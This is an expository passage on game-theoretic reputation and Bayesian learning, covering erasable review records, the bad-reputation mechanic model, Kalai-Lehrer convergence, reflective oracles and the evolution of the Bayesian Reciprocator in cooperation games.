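A reputation can last if something keeps renewing the doubt about an agent's type. Cripps and colleagues suggest models in which the type changes over time, including one by Phelan about public trust in a government. In the regulator example, suppose a new regulator, possibly a tough one, may take over in any round. The bank then never becomes certain about the regulator's type, so an opportunistic regulator has to remain diligent to convince the bank that it is tough. Özdoğan notes that both reputations can then last, but auditing is constant, which leaves the players with payoffs of 0 and 2.

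*Lecture 10* (Wolitzky, 2024) describes a related model from Mailath and Samuelson (2001). A firm is either competent or inept, and only a competent firm can make an effort. Buyers see the quality of past products and pay according to the quality they expect. In each round, the firm's type is redrawn with probability λ, and buyers do not see when this happens.

If λ is zero, a competent firm makes no effort in any equilibrium without randomisation. Suppose effort produces good quality with probability 2/3 and no effort with probability 1/3, and buyers begin with even odds that the firm is competent. If they expected competent firms to make an effort, 20 good results in a row would raise those odds to about a million to one. One bad result would then lower the posterior by only about a millionth, so the firm could safely stop trying. Buyers would anticipate this and pay no more for its product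 than for an inept firm's. The reputation would therefore bring no reward, and the firm would have no incentive to build it either.

With a 5 per cent chance that the firm's type is redrawn in each round, the posterior probability that the firm is competent never exceeds about 0.95. From there, a bad result lowers it to about 0.89, which reduces the prices the firm can charge later. If the cost of effort is low enough, there is an equilibrium in which competent firms make an effort in every round. There is also an equilibrium in which they never do. If the type were redrawn every round, past quality would reveal nothing about the current firm, and effort would again be pointless.

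This remedy works only because buyers can never be sure that the firm is competent. Reputations can also pass to firms that did not earn them. Mailath and Samuelson found that when new firms can buy existing brand names, competent firms buy middling reputations and build them up, while some inept firms buy high reputations and run them down.

Wolitzky also covers Holmström's model of a worker whose ability nobody knows, including the worker. Employers pay for expected output, so the worker makes an effort in order to look able. If ability never changes, each year's output affects the employers' estimate of ability less than the previous year's did, so effort dwindles. When the initial uncertainty about ability is as large as the yearly variation due to luck, the latest output accounts for about a tenth of the estimate after ten years and a hundredth after a hundred. If ability keeps drifting,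 effort settles at a positive level, which is higher when the drift is larger relative to the variation due to luck.

In a model by Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, a firm's type is its current quality, which depends on past investment. The kind of news buyers receive determines when the firm invests. If occasional breakthroughs prove that quality is high, the firm invests only while its reputation is low, so its reputation rises and falls forever. If breakdowns prove that quality is low, the firm invests only while its reputation is high. Buyers then approach certainty either that quality is high or that it is low.

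### Short records and erased ones

Buyers also remain uncertain if they see only a little of the past. Suppose they see the last ten results and expect opportunists always to cut corners. With a prior of 0.01 and the success rates of 2/3 and 1/3, ten good results raise the posterior for the honest type to about 0.91. Ten bad results lower it to about 0.00001, but the seller can replace this record in another ten rounds, so its latest results continue to matter.

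In *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records*, Pei (2023) credits Ekmekci (2011) and Vong (2022) with rating systems that give patient sellers an incentive to sustain their reputations. In Liu's 2011 model, each buyer decides how much information about the seller's history to acquire. Limiting what buyers know deprives them of warnings they could have used. A seller may exploit buyers again once they can no longer see its last betrayal, as in the cycles in Liu and Skrzypacz's model.

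In Pei's model, the seller decides what stays on record. Pei cites a 2015 study by Nosko and Tadelis in which 99.3 per cent of eBay reviews were positive although many customers were dissatisfied, which suggests that sellers may be removing bad reviews. The table gives one version of the payoffs, with the firm's listed first.

| | Buyer trusts | Buyer distrusts |
|---|---|---|
| **High quality** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 |
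| **Low quality** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

The honest type always supplies high quality and never erases anything. An opportunist chooses its quality and can erase its latest action, here at a cost of 0.1. Buyers see the actions that remain, but not how many are missing or how old the firm is.

An opportunist can keep its record unchanged by supplying low quality and erasing it. Compared with supplying high quality, this saves 0.5 and costs 0.1, for a net gain of 0.4. High quality is therefore worthwhile only if another good entry adds at least 0.4 to the present value of the firm's later payoffs. At δ = 0.99, that present value is at most about 148.5, so no more than about 370 entries can each add 0.4. An opportunist therefore stops extending its record after at most about 370 good entries.

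Suppose that firms last 100,000 rounds on average but still discount future payoffs at 0.99. Honest firms spend less than 0.4 per cent of their time with records that short. If 90 per cent of firms were honest and every opportunist kept a clean record, only about 3 per cent of the firms with such short records would be honest. Each opportunist supplies high quality at most about 370 times in its life, so the opportunists among them would almost never supply it, and buyers would not trust firms with such short records.

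Customers can trust a firm with a short record only if many opportunists have already revealed themselves through low quality on their records. An opportunist will reveal itself only if doing so is worth at least as much as continuing to hide, and it earns nothing afterwards. When firms live long enough, an opportunist's expected payoff at the start is therefore close to 0 in every equilibrium. It still has a reason to build a reputation, because with a long enough good record it can expect an average payoff above 1 from then on. But building that record takes so long that the early losses cancel the gain.

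Pei also considers letting honest firms reveal only part of their records. Whatever disclosure rule they adopt, a sufficiently long-lived opportunist cannot earn more than it would if buyers had no information. In this example, the opportunist's payoff remains close to 0 if fewer than half of all firms are honest. If 90 per cent are honest, hiding the records altogether would make buyers trust every firm, and opportunists would cheat them every time.

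### An honest mechanic with a bad reputation

In the models discussed so far, buyers risked trusting an opportunist for too long. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) presents a market in which an honest agent's wish to look honest destroys all the gains from trade.

Suppose a mechanic serves a series of motorists. Each car needs either a new engine or a tune-up, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. The right repair is worth 1 to the motorist, the wrong repair −2, and staying away 0. An honest mechanic has the same payoffs as the motorist. A dishonest one replaces the engine every time. Later motorists see which repairs the mechanic made, but not which repairs the cars needed.

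Suppose motorists initially think there is a 1 per cent chance that the mechanic is dishonest. A lone motorist would hire the mechanic, and an honest mechanic would do the right repair. If an honest mechanic kept doing the right repair for later customers, a tune-up would prove the mechanic honest, while each engine replacement would double the odds of dishonesty. Motorists would stop hiring the mechanic when the probability of dishonesty exceeded 2/3, which would take eight engine replacements in a row. The chance that an honest mechanic's first eight cars all need new engines is only 1 in 256.

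The problem begins once a mechanic has replaced seven engines. If the next car also needs a new engine, an honest mechanic who replaces it gets 1 but is never hired again. Doing an unnecessary tune-up instead gives the mechanic −2 but proves that the mechanic is honest. If motorists always hire a mechanic they know to be honest, the tune-up is worth −2 + δ/(1 − δ), which is more than 1 when δ is above 0.75. A patient honest mechanic will therefore do a tune-up whatever the car needs.

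The next motorist can work this out. A mechanic who always does tune-ups is no more useful than one who always replaces engines, since either gives the motorist −0.5 on average. So nobody will hire a mechanic who has replaced seven engines, even one who is probably honest. A mechanic who has replaced six then has the same reason to avoid replacing a seventh, so nobody will hire that mechanic either. The same reasoning applies at each earlier stage, so even the first motorist stays away.

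If we drop the assumption that motorists always hire a mechanic they know to be honest, some equilibria include occasional hiring. Wolitzky reports that Ely and Välimäki proved that an honest mechanic's payoff still approaches 0 as δ approaches 1. The earlier guarantee for patient sellers doesn't help the mechanic, because motorists who stay away learn nothing about what the mechanic would have done.

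*When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2002) looks for the features that produce this collapse. Customers must be free to stay away, and any conduct that would attract them must sometimes look like evidence of a bad type. The agent must also be able to avoid that appearance by doing something less useful. The paper suggests that the same problem could affect doctors, stockbrokers and other expert advisers.

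Committed honest mechanics, who do the right repair whatever it does to their reputations, can keep the market from failing if there are enough of them. With these payoffs, motorists always hire if the probability that a mechanic is committed to honesty is above 1/3. When both committed types are rare, the honest ones must be vastly more common than the dishonest ones to prevent this failure, because an ordinary honest mechanic still gains by avoiding engine replacements.

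In this example, the market would work better if motorists had no records, since each would then hire the mechanic at the initial 1 per cent risk. *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory* examines what happens when motorists see only recent repairs. If they saw just the last seven, they could never become suspicious enough to stay away, and an honest mechanic could do the right repair every time. But the record would also never protect them from a dishonest one. With a longer record, the bad reputation returns, and one motorist's decision to stay away can lead later ones to do the same. No record covering a fixed number of recent periods can be informative without also tempting the mechanic into harmful repairs. Ely and Välimäki show that the losses can be avoided if the motorists also have long-run objectives.

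## Two Bayesian learners with no fixed types

The buyers in the earlier models were unsure which type of seller they faced, but in equilibrium they knew how each type would behave. Two agents that have just met may each have only a vague idea of the rule the other follows, and that rule may depend on what the other is learning. Kalai and Lehrer asked whether such agents would still reach an equilibrium if each began with its own beliefs about the other's strategy, updated them by Bayes' rule and always chose its best response.

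A strategy here gives the probability of each action after every possible history. The survey article *Belief Learning* explains that any belief about which strategy a partner uses is equivalent to a single forecasting rule. For example, suppose an agent thinks its partner helps with some fixed probability q and considers every value of q equally likely. After seeing m acts of help in t rounds, it forecasts help with probability (m + 1)/(t + 2), so three acts of help in four rounds give 2/3. This forecast is the partner's reputation, and it doesn't refer to types.

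### When forecasts become accurate

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to infinitely repeated games in which each player knows its own payoffs and sees every action. Players needn't know each other's payoffs or believe that the other is rational. But each player must give positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the strategies the players actually follow, a condition called absolute continuity. The condition holds if each player's prior gives some positive probability, however small, to its opponent's actual strategy. Such a prior is said to contain a grain of truth.

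Forecasts then become accurate for the same reason that, in Gossner's argument, buyers cannot distrust an honest seller for ever. If a player gives the true strategy prior probability w, its expected forecasting errors, measured by relative entropy, total at most ln(1/w) across all rounds, so they shrink towards zero as the game goes on.

A patient player needs more than a good forecast of the next round, because its best response depends on the whole future. Suppose the agent that considers every q equally likely has a partner who always helps. After 98 acts of help, the agent forecasts help in the next round with probability 0.99. But it assigns a probability of only about 0.5 to help in all of the next 100 rounds, and zero to help in every later round. More evidence will never raise that last probability above zero, because the prior gave q = 1 a probability of zero.

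Now suppose the agent reserves a probability of 0.01 for a partner that always helps and spreads the rest evenly as before. Its posterior for permanent help reaches about 0.5 after 99 acts of help and 0.99 after 9,999. This stronger kind of learning is called merging. Let P(A | h) be the true probability of an event A after a history h, and let P̂(A | h) be the probability the player gives it. The player's beliefs merge with the truth if, with probability 1, the largest value of

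|P(A | h) − P̂(A | h)|

over all events A goes to zero as the history grows. The events may concern the next round, the next thousand or the entire future.

Once beliefs have merged, each player chooses its best response to a nearly correct forecast. Kalai and Lehrer concluded that, for any ε above zero, play eventually becomes almost indistinguishable from play in an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than ε by changing its strategy.

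The agents' forecasts are accurate only about situations that actually arise. Two agents may help each other for ever because each believes that a single refusal would end all cooperation. Both would in fact forgive a refusal, but neither ever refuses, so neither finds out. *Belief Learning* cites a second 1993 paper by Kalai and Lehrer on this problem. Changing what the players would do in situations that never arise can turn their strategies into an equilibrium without altering what happens. The two agents therefore behave as they would in an equilibrium, even though the punishment each fears would not occur.

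### Helping until a certain date

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) discusses a simple case from Kalai and Lehrer's paper. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player expects the other to follow a version of grim trigger, which means helping until a certain date, or until someone refuses, and then refusing forever. If the date is "never", this is ordinary grim trigger. A player's best response to any belief about the date is another strategy of the same kind.

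The payoffs of the helping game show how much depends on the priors. Let δ be 0.9, and suppose an agent gives probability p to a partner that will never refuse first and 1 − p to one that will refuse from round 1. If the agent keeps helping as long as its partner does, it expects 20p − (1 − p). If it refuses at once, it expects 3p. Helping is better when

20p − (1 − p) ≥ 3p, or p ≥ 1/18,

which is about 0.056. The table shows what happens to agents just above and just below this threshold.

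| First agent's p | Second agent's p | Resulting play |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.06 | Both help in every round |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | Both refuse in every round |
| 0.06 | 0.05 | The first helps once, then both refuse for ever |

All of these agents have a grain of truth and forecast correctly from round 2 onwards. In the last row, the second agent learns that its partner had been willing to help for ever, but only after its own refusal has set off the punishment. Patience makes cooperation more likely, since the threshold, (1 − δ)/(2δ), falls to about 0.005 at δ = 0.99. But a sufficiently pessimistic pair will still refuse from the start.

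Cooperation can also last for a while and then end. Suppose each agent is 96 per cent sure that the other will first refuse to help in round 11, gives 2 per cent to "never" and spreads the remaining 2 per cent over all the other dates. Each wants to refuse just before its partner does, so both help for nine rounds and refuse in round 10. The early refusal surprises them both, but their priors gave it some probability, and afterwards they correctly expect only refusal. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, note that learners of this kind always end up either both cooperating for ever or both defecting for ever after some date. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, and Kalai and Lehrer's theorem is consistent with either.

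### Best responses that nobody expected

Leike and colleagues also point out that adding tit-for-tat to this set removes the grain of truth. For example, suppose an agent with δ = 0.9 assigns a 30 per cent chance to tit-for-tat, a 70 per cent chance to a partner that will refuse from round 5, and almost none to any other strategy. Its best plan is to help for four rounds and refuse in the fifth. If the partner helps in round 5, the partner must be playing tit-for-tat, so the agent goes back to helping and accepts one round of retaliation.

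| Plan from round 5 | Against tit-for-tat | Against refusal from round 5 | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help, and continue if the partner helped | 20 | −1 | 5.3 |
| Refuse, and make up if the partner helped | 18.3 | 0 | 5.5 |

No strategy in the enlarged set behaves like this, because tit-for-tat never refuses first and grim trigger never helps again after a refusal. A partner that considered only the strategies in the enlarged set would therefore have given the agent's real strategy a probability of zero. Adding that strategy to the set doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because the best responses to beliefs that include it may also lie outside the set.

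Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that this difficulty is very general. *Belief Learning* describes the result in terms of three properties one might want from a set of strategies that players consider possible:

- players learn to predict each other whenever both use strategies from the set (learnability);
- if the set contains a strategy, it also contains certain variations on it (richness);
- the set contains a best response to each player's beliefs (consistency).

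For large classes of repeated games, no beliefs have all three properties at once. For instance, if each player thinks the other remembers only the last k rounds, the first two properties hold, but a best response requires remembering more than k rounds.

Matching pennies shows where the conflict comes from. Suppose the player who wants the coins to match has a best response that never randomises. If the other player's set of strategies is rich, it includes one that computes this choice in every round and shows the opposite side. The first player would start winning if it learned to predict that strategy, but it loses every round by construction, so it can't have learned to predict it.

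The theorem applies more directly to games like matching pennies than to cooperation. Wyeth and colleagues state it for games in which no player has a weakly dominant action, meaning one that is never worse than the alternatives whatever the partner does. Refusing is such an action in the prisoner's dilemma, so the theorem does not cover that game. There, two agents can satisfy all three properties if each expects the other to help with some fixed probability q. Each believes its actions cannot affect the other's future conduct, so both always refuse, and both learn to expect refusal. Their beliefs are consistent because they leave out the conditional strategies that could make helping worthwhile. If the agents consider tit-for-tat a real possibility, consistency can fail, as the earlier example shows.

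Nachbar's result also doesn't rule out convergence. *Belief Learning* gives the example of fictitious play, in which players forecast from past frequencies. Their best responses usually fall outside the set of strategies they expect, but a version with slightly imperfect optimisation still converges to approximate equilibrium in every zero-sum game, including matching pennies. It also converges in games that players can solve by eliminating dominated actions, so in the prisoner's dilemma it leads to mutual refusal. Norman (2022), in *The possibility of Bayesian learning in repeated games*, also accepts Nachbar's inconsistency and asks separately whether Bayesian learners converge to Nash play.

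The other option is to give up richness. Learnable and consistent beliefs lead to equilibrium play, but *Belief Learning* describes such beliefs as "partially equilibrated", because they exclude strategies that a player with no prior knowledge would have no obvious reason to exclude. Part of the equilibrium is then assumed in the beliefs rather than learned. When the article appeared, it was an open question whether weaker conditions could still count as sensible.

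### Agents that can predict one another

If two computer agents each choose an action by running the other's program, each simulation contains another, and none ever finishes. Leike and colleagues remark that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment, but two agents can't both satisfy this when each is part of the other's environment.

Their solution gives all agents access to a reflective oracle. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program might be unable to settle by itself. An agent can ask this one whether a given program, on a given input, will output 1 with probability greater than p. That program may consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, but it may answer at random if the two are equal. If the program might never finish, the oracle assigns the missing probability to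 the possible outputs.

Letting the oracle randomise prevents paradoxes. For example, a program could query the oracle about whether the program is more likely than not to output 1, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering no would also be wrong, because the program would then always output 1. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, the only case in which a random answer is correct.

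Leike and colleagues consider all the strategies that a program with access to this oracle can carry out. These include every computable strategy, such as tit-for-tat. The class also contains best responses to its own strategies.

One can list all the programs and give each a positive prior probability. Wyeth and colleagues construct a forecasting rule that is itself in the class. For each strategy in the class, the rule always assigns at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the strategy would assign, so an agent using the rule has a grain of truth about every opponent in the class.

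Second, the oracle lets an agent find its best action even when two actions are tied. Suppose that, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, helping is worth 0.6 and refusing 0.5. The agent describes a program that outputs "help" with probability

½ (1 + 0.6 − 0.5) = 0.55

and asks whether this is above 1/2. The oracle says yes, so the agent helps. An agent that only approximated the two values might never discover that they were equal. Here, a tie gives a probability of exactly 1/2, and the oracle chooses for it.

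Wyeth and colleagues use this class to meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions, which they say the 2016 paper did not fully meet. Bayesian agents that know the repeated game and use the broad forecasting rule to predict their opponents eventually play approximately as in an ε-Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future end up randomising about equally between heads and tails, although a Bayesian player never expects to gain by randomising. The mixture arises because the oracle answers randomly when there is a tie.

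These random answers also let the class avoid Nachbar's theorem. In the form that Wyeth and colleagues give, the theorem requires that for every randomising strategy, the set contains a deterministic strategy whose choices the randomising one would always make with at least some fixed probability. The oracle class fails this requirement because one of its strategies queries the oracle in round t for what the t-th program on the list would do, and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy is somewhere on the list, so each eventually makes a choice that this strategy would never make.

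Foster and Young found a different obstacle. If nature adds a small random amount, drawn from a continuous range, to each player's payoffs in matching pennies, the two actions almost never have exactly equal value, so rational players don't randomise. Then either they fail to predict each other, or one of them fails to exploit a predictable opponent. *Belief Learning* adds that play may still look like an equilibrium to an outsider who knows the payoffs but not the strategies, because each player's fixed choices look random to that outsider. The result doesn't apply to Wyeth and colleagues because their class is countable, which excludes arbitrary changes of this kind, and because the oracle can shift the agents' beliefs enough to create exact ties. Their theorem therefore covers a broad range of strategies but depends on a rather delicate adjustment of beliefs.

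No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly. Leike and colleagues proved that at least one is limit-computable, meaning a program can produce a series of answers that approach the right ones. Anyone could stop the program and use its latest answer, but they wouldn't know how close it was to the right one.

The assumption that all agents consult the same oracle is harder to defend. Many reflective oracles exist, and they can settle ties and unfinished computations differently. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify the assumption for people in general, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. A shared oracle coordinates the agents' beliefs before play begins, much as excluding awkward strategies does in other solutions. It also doesn't ensure cooperation, because the weights agents give to different programs can still lead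 them to refuse permanently to cooperate.

### Learning an unknown game

If a Bayesian agent must also learn what game it is playing, a grain of truth is not enough for it to end up acting well. If it believes an untried action could do permanent harm, it may never try the action, and so never learn that the belief is wrong.

Leike and colleagues therefore turn to Thompson sampling, which explores more. The agent draws one hypothesis about its environment at random from its current posterior and acts as if it were true for a number of rounds. Then it updates its beliefs and draws again. If all agents do this over a suitable class of environments, the probability that each is playing within ε of a best response approaches 1 in any computable game. Wyeth and colleagues show that the agents don't need to know at the start that other agents exist.

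Exploration can end cooperation. Suppose two agents are helping each other, and one happens to pick the hypothesis that its partner will keep helping whatever it does. That agent then refuses to help, and if its partner is playing grim trigger, cooperation ends for good. Refusing is then the best response for both. This still counts as success under the theorem because the benchmark is the best strategy available after what has already happened, not what the agent could have had if it had never experimented.

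Wyeth and colleagues also apply the oracle to Self-AIXI, an agent that is uncertain about its own strategy. It is a variant of AIXI, a theoretical Bayesian agent for unknown environments. Self-AIXI forecasts its future actions, as it would forecast another agent's, instead of planning them all, and picks the current action that looks best given that forecast. For this to work, its real strategy should be among those it considers possible, and the reflective-oracle class provides agents for which this is true. Nobody has yet proved that such an agent eventually does as well as one that plans ahead, because the existing argument needs a further condition that has not been shown to hold for any class of strategies and environments.

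### Haggling with incomplete hypotheses

All these approaches require an agent to include a full probabilistic forecast of its partner in its prior. Infra-Bayesian haggling, a proposal for repeated games, relaxes this requirement by allowing hypotheses that leave parts of the partner's behavior open. One such hypothesis might be "if I help in every round, my partner will too", with no claim about what happens otherwise. The real partner only has to fit this description, so the agent can learn something useful about a partner too complicated for it to model.

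In the simplest version, an agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses and works out the payoff each would guarantee it. It picks one of the most promising at random, with probability proportional to its prior, and acts on it until its partner does something the hypothesis rules out. It then discards that hypothesis and picks again from the rest. The list always includes the hypothesis that anything can happen, which no observation can contradict.

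In the helping game, both agents begin by hoping that the other will help while they refuse, for a payoff of 3 per round. Both therefore refuse, and neither gets what it hoped for. They might next try hypotheses worth 2.5, in which the partner always helps and the agent helps only every second time. These are also incompatible, because together the agents can get at most 4 per round. They keep lowering their demands until both can be met at once, for example at 2 each. That outcome is Pareto-efficient, meaning neither agent could get more without the other getting less.

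Agents with compatible demands still have to start cooperating at the same time. To help with this, the proposal includes "password" hypotheses, under which the partner will cooperate once the agent has played a particular sequence of actions. If both agents try many passwords of different lengths, they may eventually each finish one at the same time. Each then sees the cooperation it expected and has no reason to stop cooperating.

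Only the part of the proposal about one agent has been proved. If its partner's real behavior fits some hypothesis on the list, then in the limit as δ approaches 1, the agent's average payoff is at least what that hypothesis guarantees. The proof also requires every hypothesis to be resettable, meaning that the agent can always return to the starting position after a failed experiment. This rules out the hypothesis that the partner plays grim trigger, since one refusal would make the starting position unreachable.

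The conjecture that two haggling agents will usually reach a Pareto-efficient outcome rests on an informal argument and covers only hypotheses without probabilities. It allows for exceptions, such as when one agent has far fewer ambitious hypotheses than the other. That agent may lower its demands so quickly that it falls back on the hypothesis that anything can happen. Under that hypothesis, the most it can guarantee itself in the helping game is 0, by always refusing, and its partner can then do no better than refuse as well. With three or more agents, some may settle on a deal among themselves that leaves everyone worse off than another available outcome.

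## Agents that infer whether a partner will reciprocate

The learners in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem use their forecasts to maximise their own payoffs. An agent could instead use Bayesian inference to decide how much to care about its partner's payoff, or to copy the rule its partner seems to follow. Such an agent sometimes gives up payoff that a selfish agent would take, but it may still earn more over a whole game. In evolutionary models, types that earn more leave more copies of themselves, so a type can spread even if its members never aim to maximise their earnings.

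### Caring about agents of the same kind

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, design an agent called the Bayesian Reciprocator. Theory of mind is the ability to explain others' behavior by what they want and believe. The Reciprocator i chooses the action that maximises

U_i = R_i + Σ B_ij R_j,

where R_i is its own payoff, R_j is the payoff of another agent j, and B_ij is the probability it gives to j having the same utility function. The definition is circular on purpose, since a Reciprocator cares about those who care about Reciprocators.

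In the helping game, the helper gives up 1 and the partner gains 3, so a Reciprocator helps when 3B is greater than 1, which means B is above 1/3. If helping meant giving up 2, B would have to be above 2/3. A Reciprocator doesn't help for the sake of future rounds, so it will help a trusted partner even in the last round.

The Reciprocator's main rivals are a Selfish type, which considers only its own payoff in the current round, and an Altruistic type, which always values others' payoffs as much as its own. The Reciprocator starts by giving its own type a probability of 0.5 and divides the rest equally among the other types in the competition. It also allows for agents' mistakes. At the error rate of 0.025 that Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use in most simulations, it gives a probability of 0.975 to the action a type would choose and, if there are two actions, 0.0125 to the other.

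Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, take turns deciding whether to help each other. Bob is a Reciprocator, and the table shows his beliefs about Alice, calculated with Bayes' rule.

| What has happened | Reciprocator | Selfish | Altruistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Alice helps first | 0.66 | 0.004 | 0.33 |
| Alice refuses first | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Bob refuses, then Alice refuses | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.004 |
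| Bob refuses, then Alice helps | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.96 |

The last row implies that Bob stops helping Alice once he is nearly certain she is Altruistic, because she doesn't share his utility function. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call the Reciprocator a parochial cooperator for this reason.

### Working out what the partner believes

Alice's refusal means something different when Bob has refused first, because a Reciprocator in her position would have good reason to think Bob was Selfish. To interpret her refusal correctly, Bob must work out what she believed about him.

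Suppose Bob's refusal was a slip. He still thinks Alice is probably a Reciprocator, so he helps her on his next turn. For Alice, his refusal and his help cancel out, and her beliefs about him return to 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. She then helps him too. If Bob had ignored her beliefs, he would have taken her refusal as a sign of selfishness and refused again, and one slip could have ended their cooperation.

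But Alice's beliefs about Bob also depend on what she thinks he believes about her, and so on without end. A common approach cuts off this regress after a few levels. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues object that this approximation leads to unstable beliefs and that the number of models grows exponentially with the number of levels.

Bob can use a simpler method, which is to assume that Alice believes what an outsider would believe after seeing exactly the interactions that he and Alice have both seen. Alice uses the same outsider to work out Bob's beliefs, so neither needs a further level of beliefs about beliefs. In a larger group, an agent keeps one set of beliefs for each group of observers. The number of sets of beliefs grows in proportion to the population if all interactions are private or all are public, but can reach 2ᴺ for N agents if different groups see different interactions.

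The method assumes that the agents see the same actions. If Alice misperceives Bob's action, she and Bob each continue to reason as if they had both seen the same history.

### Competing with other types

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the Reciprocator in unique, randomly generated interactions. In each one, an agent either does nothing or chooses one of several actions that give another agent more than it gives up itself, which may be nothing. After ten agents play, one copies another's type, favoring agents that earned more. Occasionally an agent switches to a random type instead. Repeating this many times gives each type's long-run share of the population.

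The Reciprocator was the most common type when each pair interacted at least three times, and the Selfish type was the most common when they interacted less. With nine interactions, the Reciprocator did better than the Selfish type at any error rate below 0.3. It usually recognised Selfish partners after a few interactions but took longer to distinguish Altruistic partners from Reciprocators, because both help at first.

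In the helping game, fewer Reciprocators are needed to outperform Selfish agents when games are longer. A lone Reciprocator among nine Selfish agents loses 1 to each of them, while each Selfish agent gains 3 from it. If there are two Reciprocators, they also help each other. Over nine rounds without slips, this earns each of them 18, enough to put them ahead of the Selfish agents. Over three rounds it earns them only 6 each, and five Reciprocators are needed to get ahead. The first few therefore need luck to spread, which random copying in a small population can provide.

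The Reciprocator could also win when agents met only once, provided others often saw their actions. It tolerated error rates above 20 per cent in agents' actions, but the Selfish type won if observers misperceived 7.5 per cent or more of actions.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the Reciprocator competed against simple rules based on the previous round. These included always refusing, always helping, tit-for-tat, a forgiving version of tit-for-tat, and "win-stay, lose-shift", which repeats its last action after a good result and switches after a bad one. Another rival was an extortion strategy, designed to gain more from cooperation than its partner. The cooperative rules failed once the error rate exceeded 0.1, while the Reciprocator still won at two to three times that rate. It also made cooperation possible in shorter games and at lower ratios of benefit to cost. The results held when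 Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues included every deterministic rule based on the last round.

These results do not show how much of the Reciprocator's advantage comes from sophisticated reasoning, because it differs from its rivals in its preferences as well as its inferences. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, compared the evolutionary success of agents with different levels of sophistication and found that cooperation favoured the less sophisticated ones. Comparing the Reciprocator with an agent that has the same utility function but no model of its partner's beliefs would help separate the effect of its reasoning from that of its preferences.

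### What an imitator could gain

An agent can fake being a Reciprocator by acting like one until it can gain by stopping. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues claim that a Reciprocator's behavior "cannot be faked or imitated without adopting it", but this applies only to an agent that acts like a Reciprocator in every situation. Such an agent would be as good a partner as a real Reciprocator.

In the helping game, each refusal by a partner multiplies the odds that it is Selfish by 78, and each act of help divides them by 78. A Reciprocator that considers only the three main types will therefore keep helping as long as its partner has helped at least as often as it has refused. An imitator can exploit this by helping in odd rounds and refusing in even ones. The Reciprocator attributes every refusal to a slip, however regular the pattern, and its belief that the partner is a Reciprocator never falls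 below 0.5. The imitator averages 2.5 per round and the Reciprocator 0.5, the same division as in the earlier folk-theorem example. Two imitators average 1 each, so against either type an imitator earns 0.5 more per round than a Reciprocator would, and imitators would take over a large population.

The simulations would not have revealed this weakness, because the Reciprocator's prior included every type in the competition and so had a grain of truth about each rival. Alternating is also a deterministic rule based on the last round, but a Reciprocator that knows about it can easily detect it. If alternators are added as a fourth type, one act of help followed by one refusal lowers the probability that the partner is a Reciprocator to below 4 per cent.

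Another kind of imitator would gain even if the prior included it. This one would help until the last round, which both players know in advance, and then refuse. Until then it would look like a Reciprocator. Over nine rounds with a Reciprocator, it would get 19, compared with 18 for another Reciprocator. Against another imitator of the same kind, it would get 1 more than a Reciprocator would. It too would therefore spread, and a type that refused one round earlier could then invade.

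Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues don't describe a test against an agent that builds trust in order to betray it. Their Selfish type refuses to help whenever helping would reduce its own payoff, and an agent that follows a rule based on the previous round can't track how many rounds remain. Another rival tries to keep its total payoff close to its partner's, but it doesn't plan a betrayal either.

### Copying a partner's rule

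A Bayesian agent can also try to learn how its partner responds without inferring what the partner wants. *Inferring to C or not to C* (Patra, Sengupta and colleagues, 2023; published in a journal as *Inferring to cooperate*, 2024) studies such an agent in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The partner follows a reactive rule (p, q), helping with probability p if the agent helped in the previous round and with probability q if the agent refused. Tit-for-tat is (1, 0), always helping is (1, 1) and always refusing is (0, 0).

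The Bayesian player begins by considering every pair (p, q) equally likely. If the partner helps, it multiplies the probability of each pair by

pc + q(1 − c),

where c is the probability with which it helped in the previous round. If the partner refuses, it multiplies by 1 minus this amount. It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Against a partner that really follows a fixed reactive rule, the most probable pair approaches the true one. The formula wastes some information, because the player knows whether it actually helped and could use that in place of c.

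Under Bayesian tit-for-tat, the player adopts the most probable pair as its own rule for the next round. Patra and colleagues also consider a less generous version, which reduces both probabilities of helping by a fixed proportion, and a more generous version, which does the same to both probabilities of refusing. If the most probable pair is (0.8, 0.3) and the proportion is 30 per cent, the less generous player uses (0.56, 0.21) and the more generous one uses (0.86, 0.51).

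To see which strategies survive selection, let π(X, Y) be the average payoff of strategy X against Y. In a very large population, the Bayesian strategy B is evolutionarily stable against a reactive rule R if

π(B, B) > π(R, B), or if π(B, B) = π(R, B) and π(B, R) > π(R, R).

To check whether R is stable, we apply the same test with B and R exchanged. Both can be stable at once, in which case the more common strategy prevents the other from spreading. If each strategy earns more than the other when rare, the two coexist. In a finite population of N players, a strategy is stable only if a single mutant earns less than the residents and has less than a 1/N chance of taking over.

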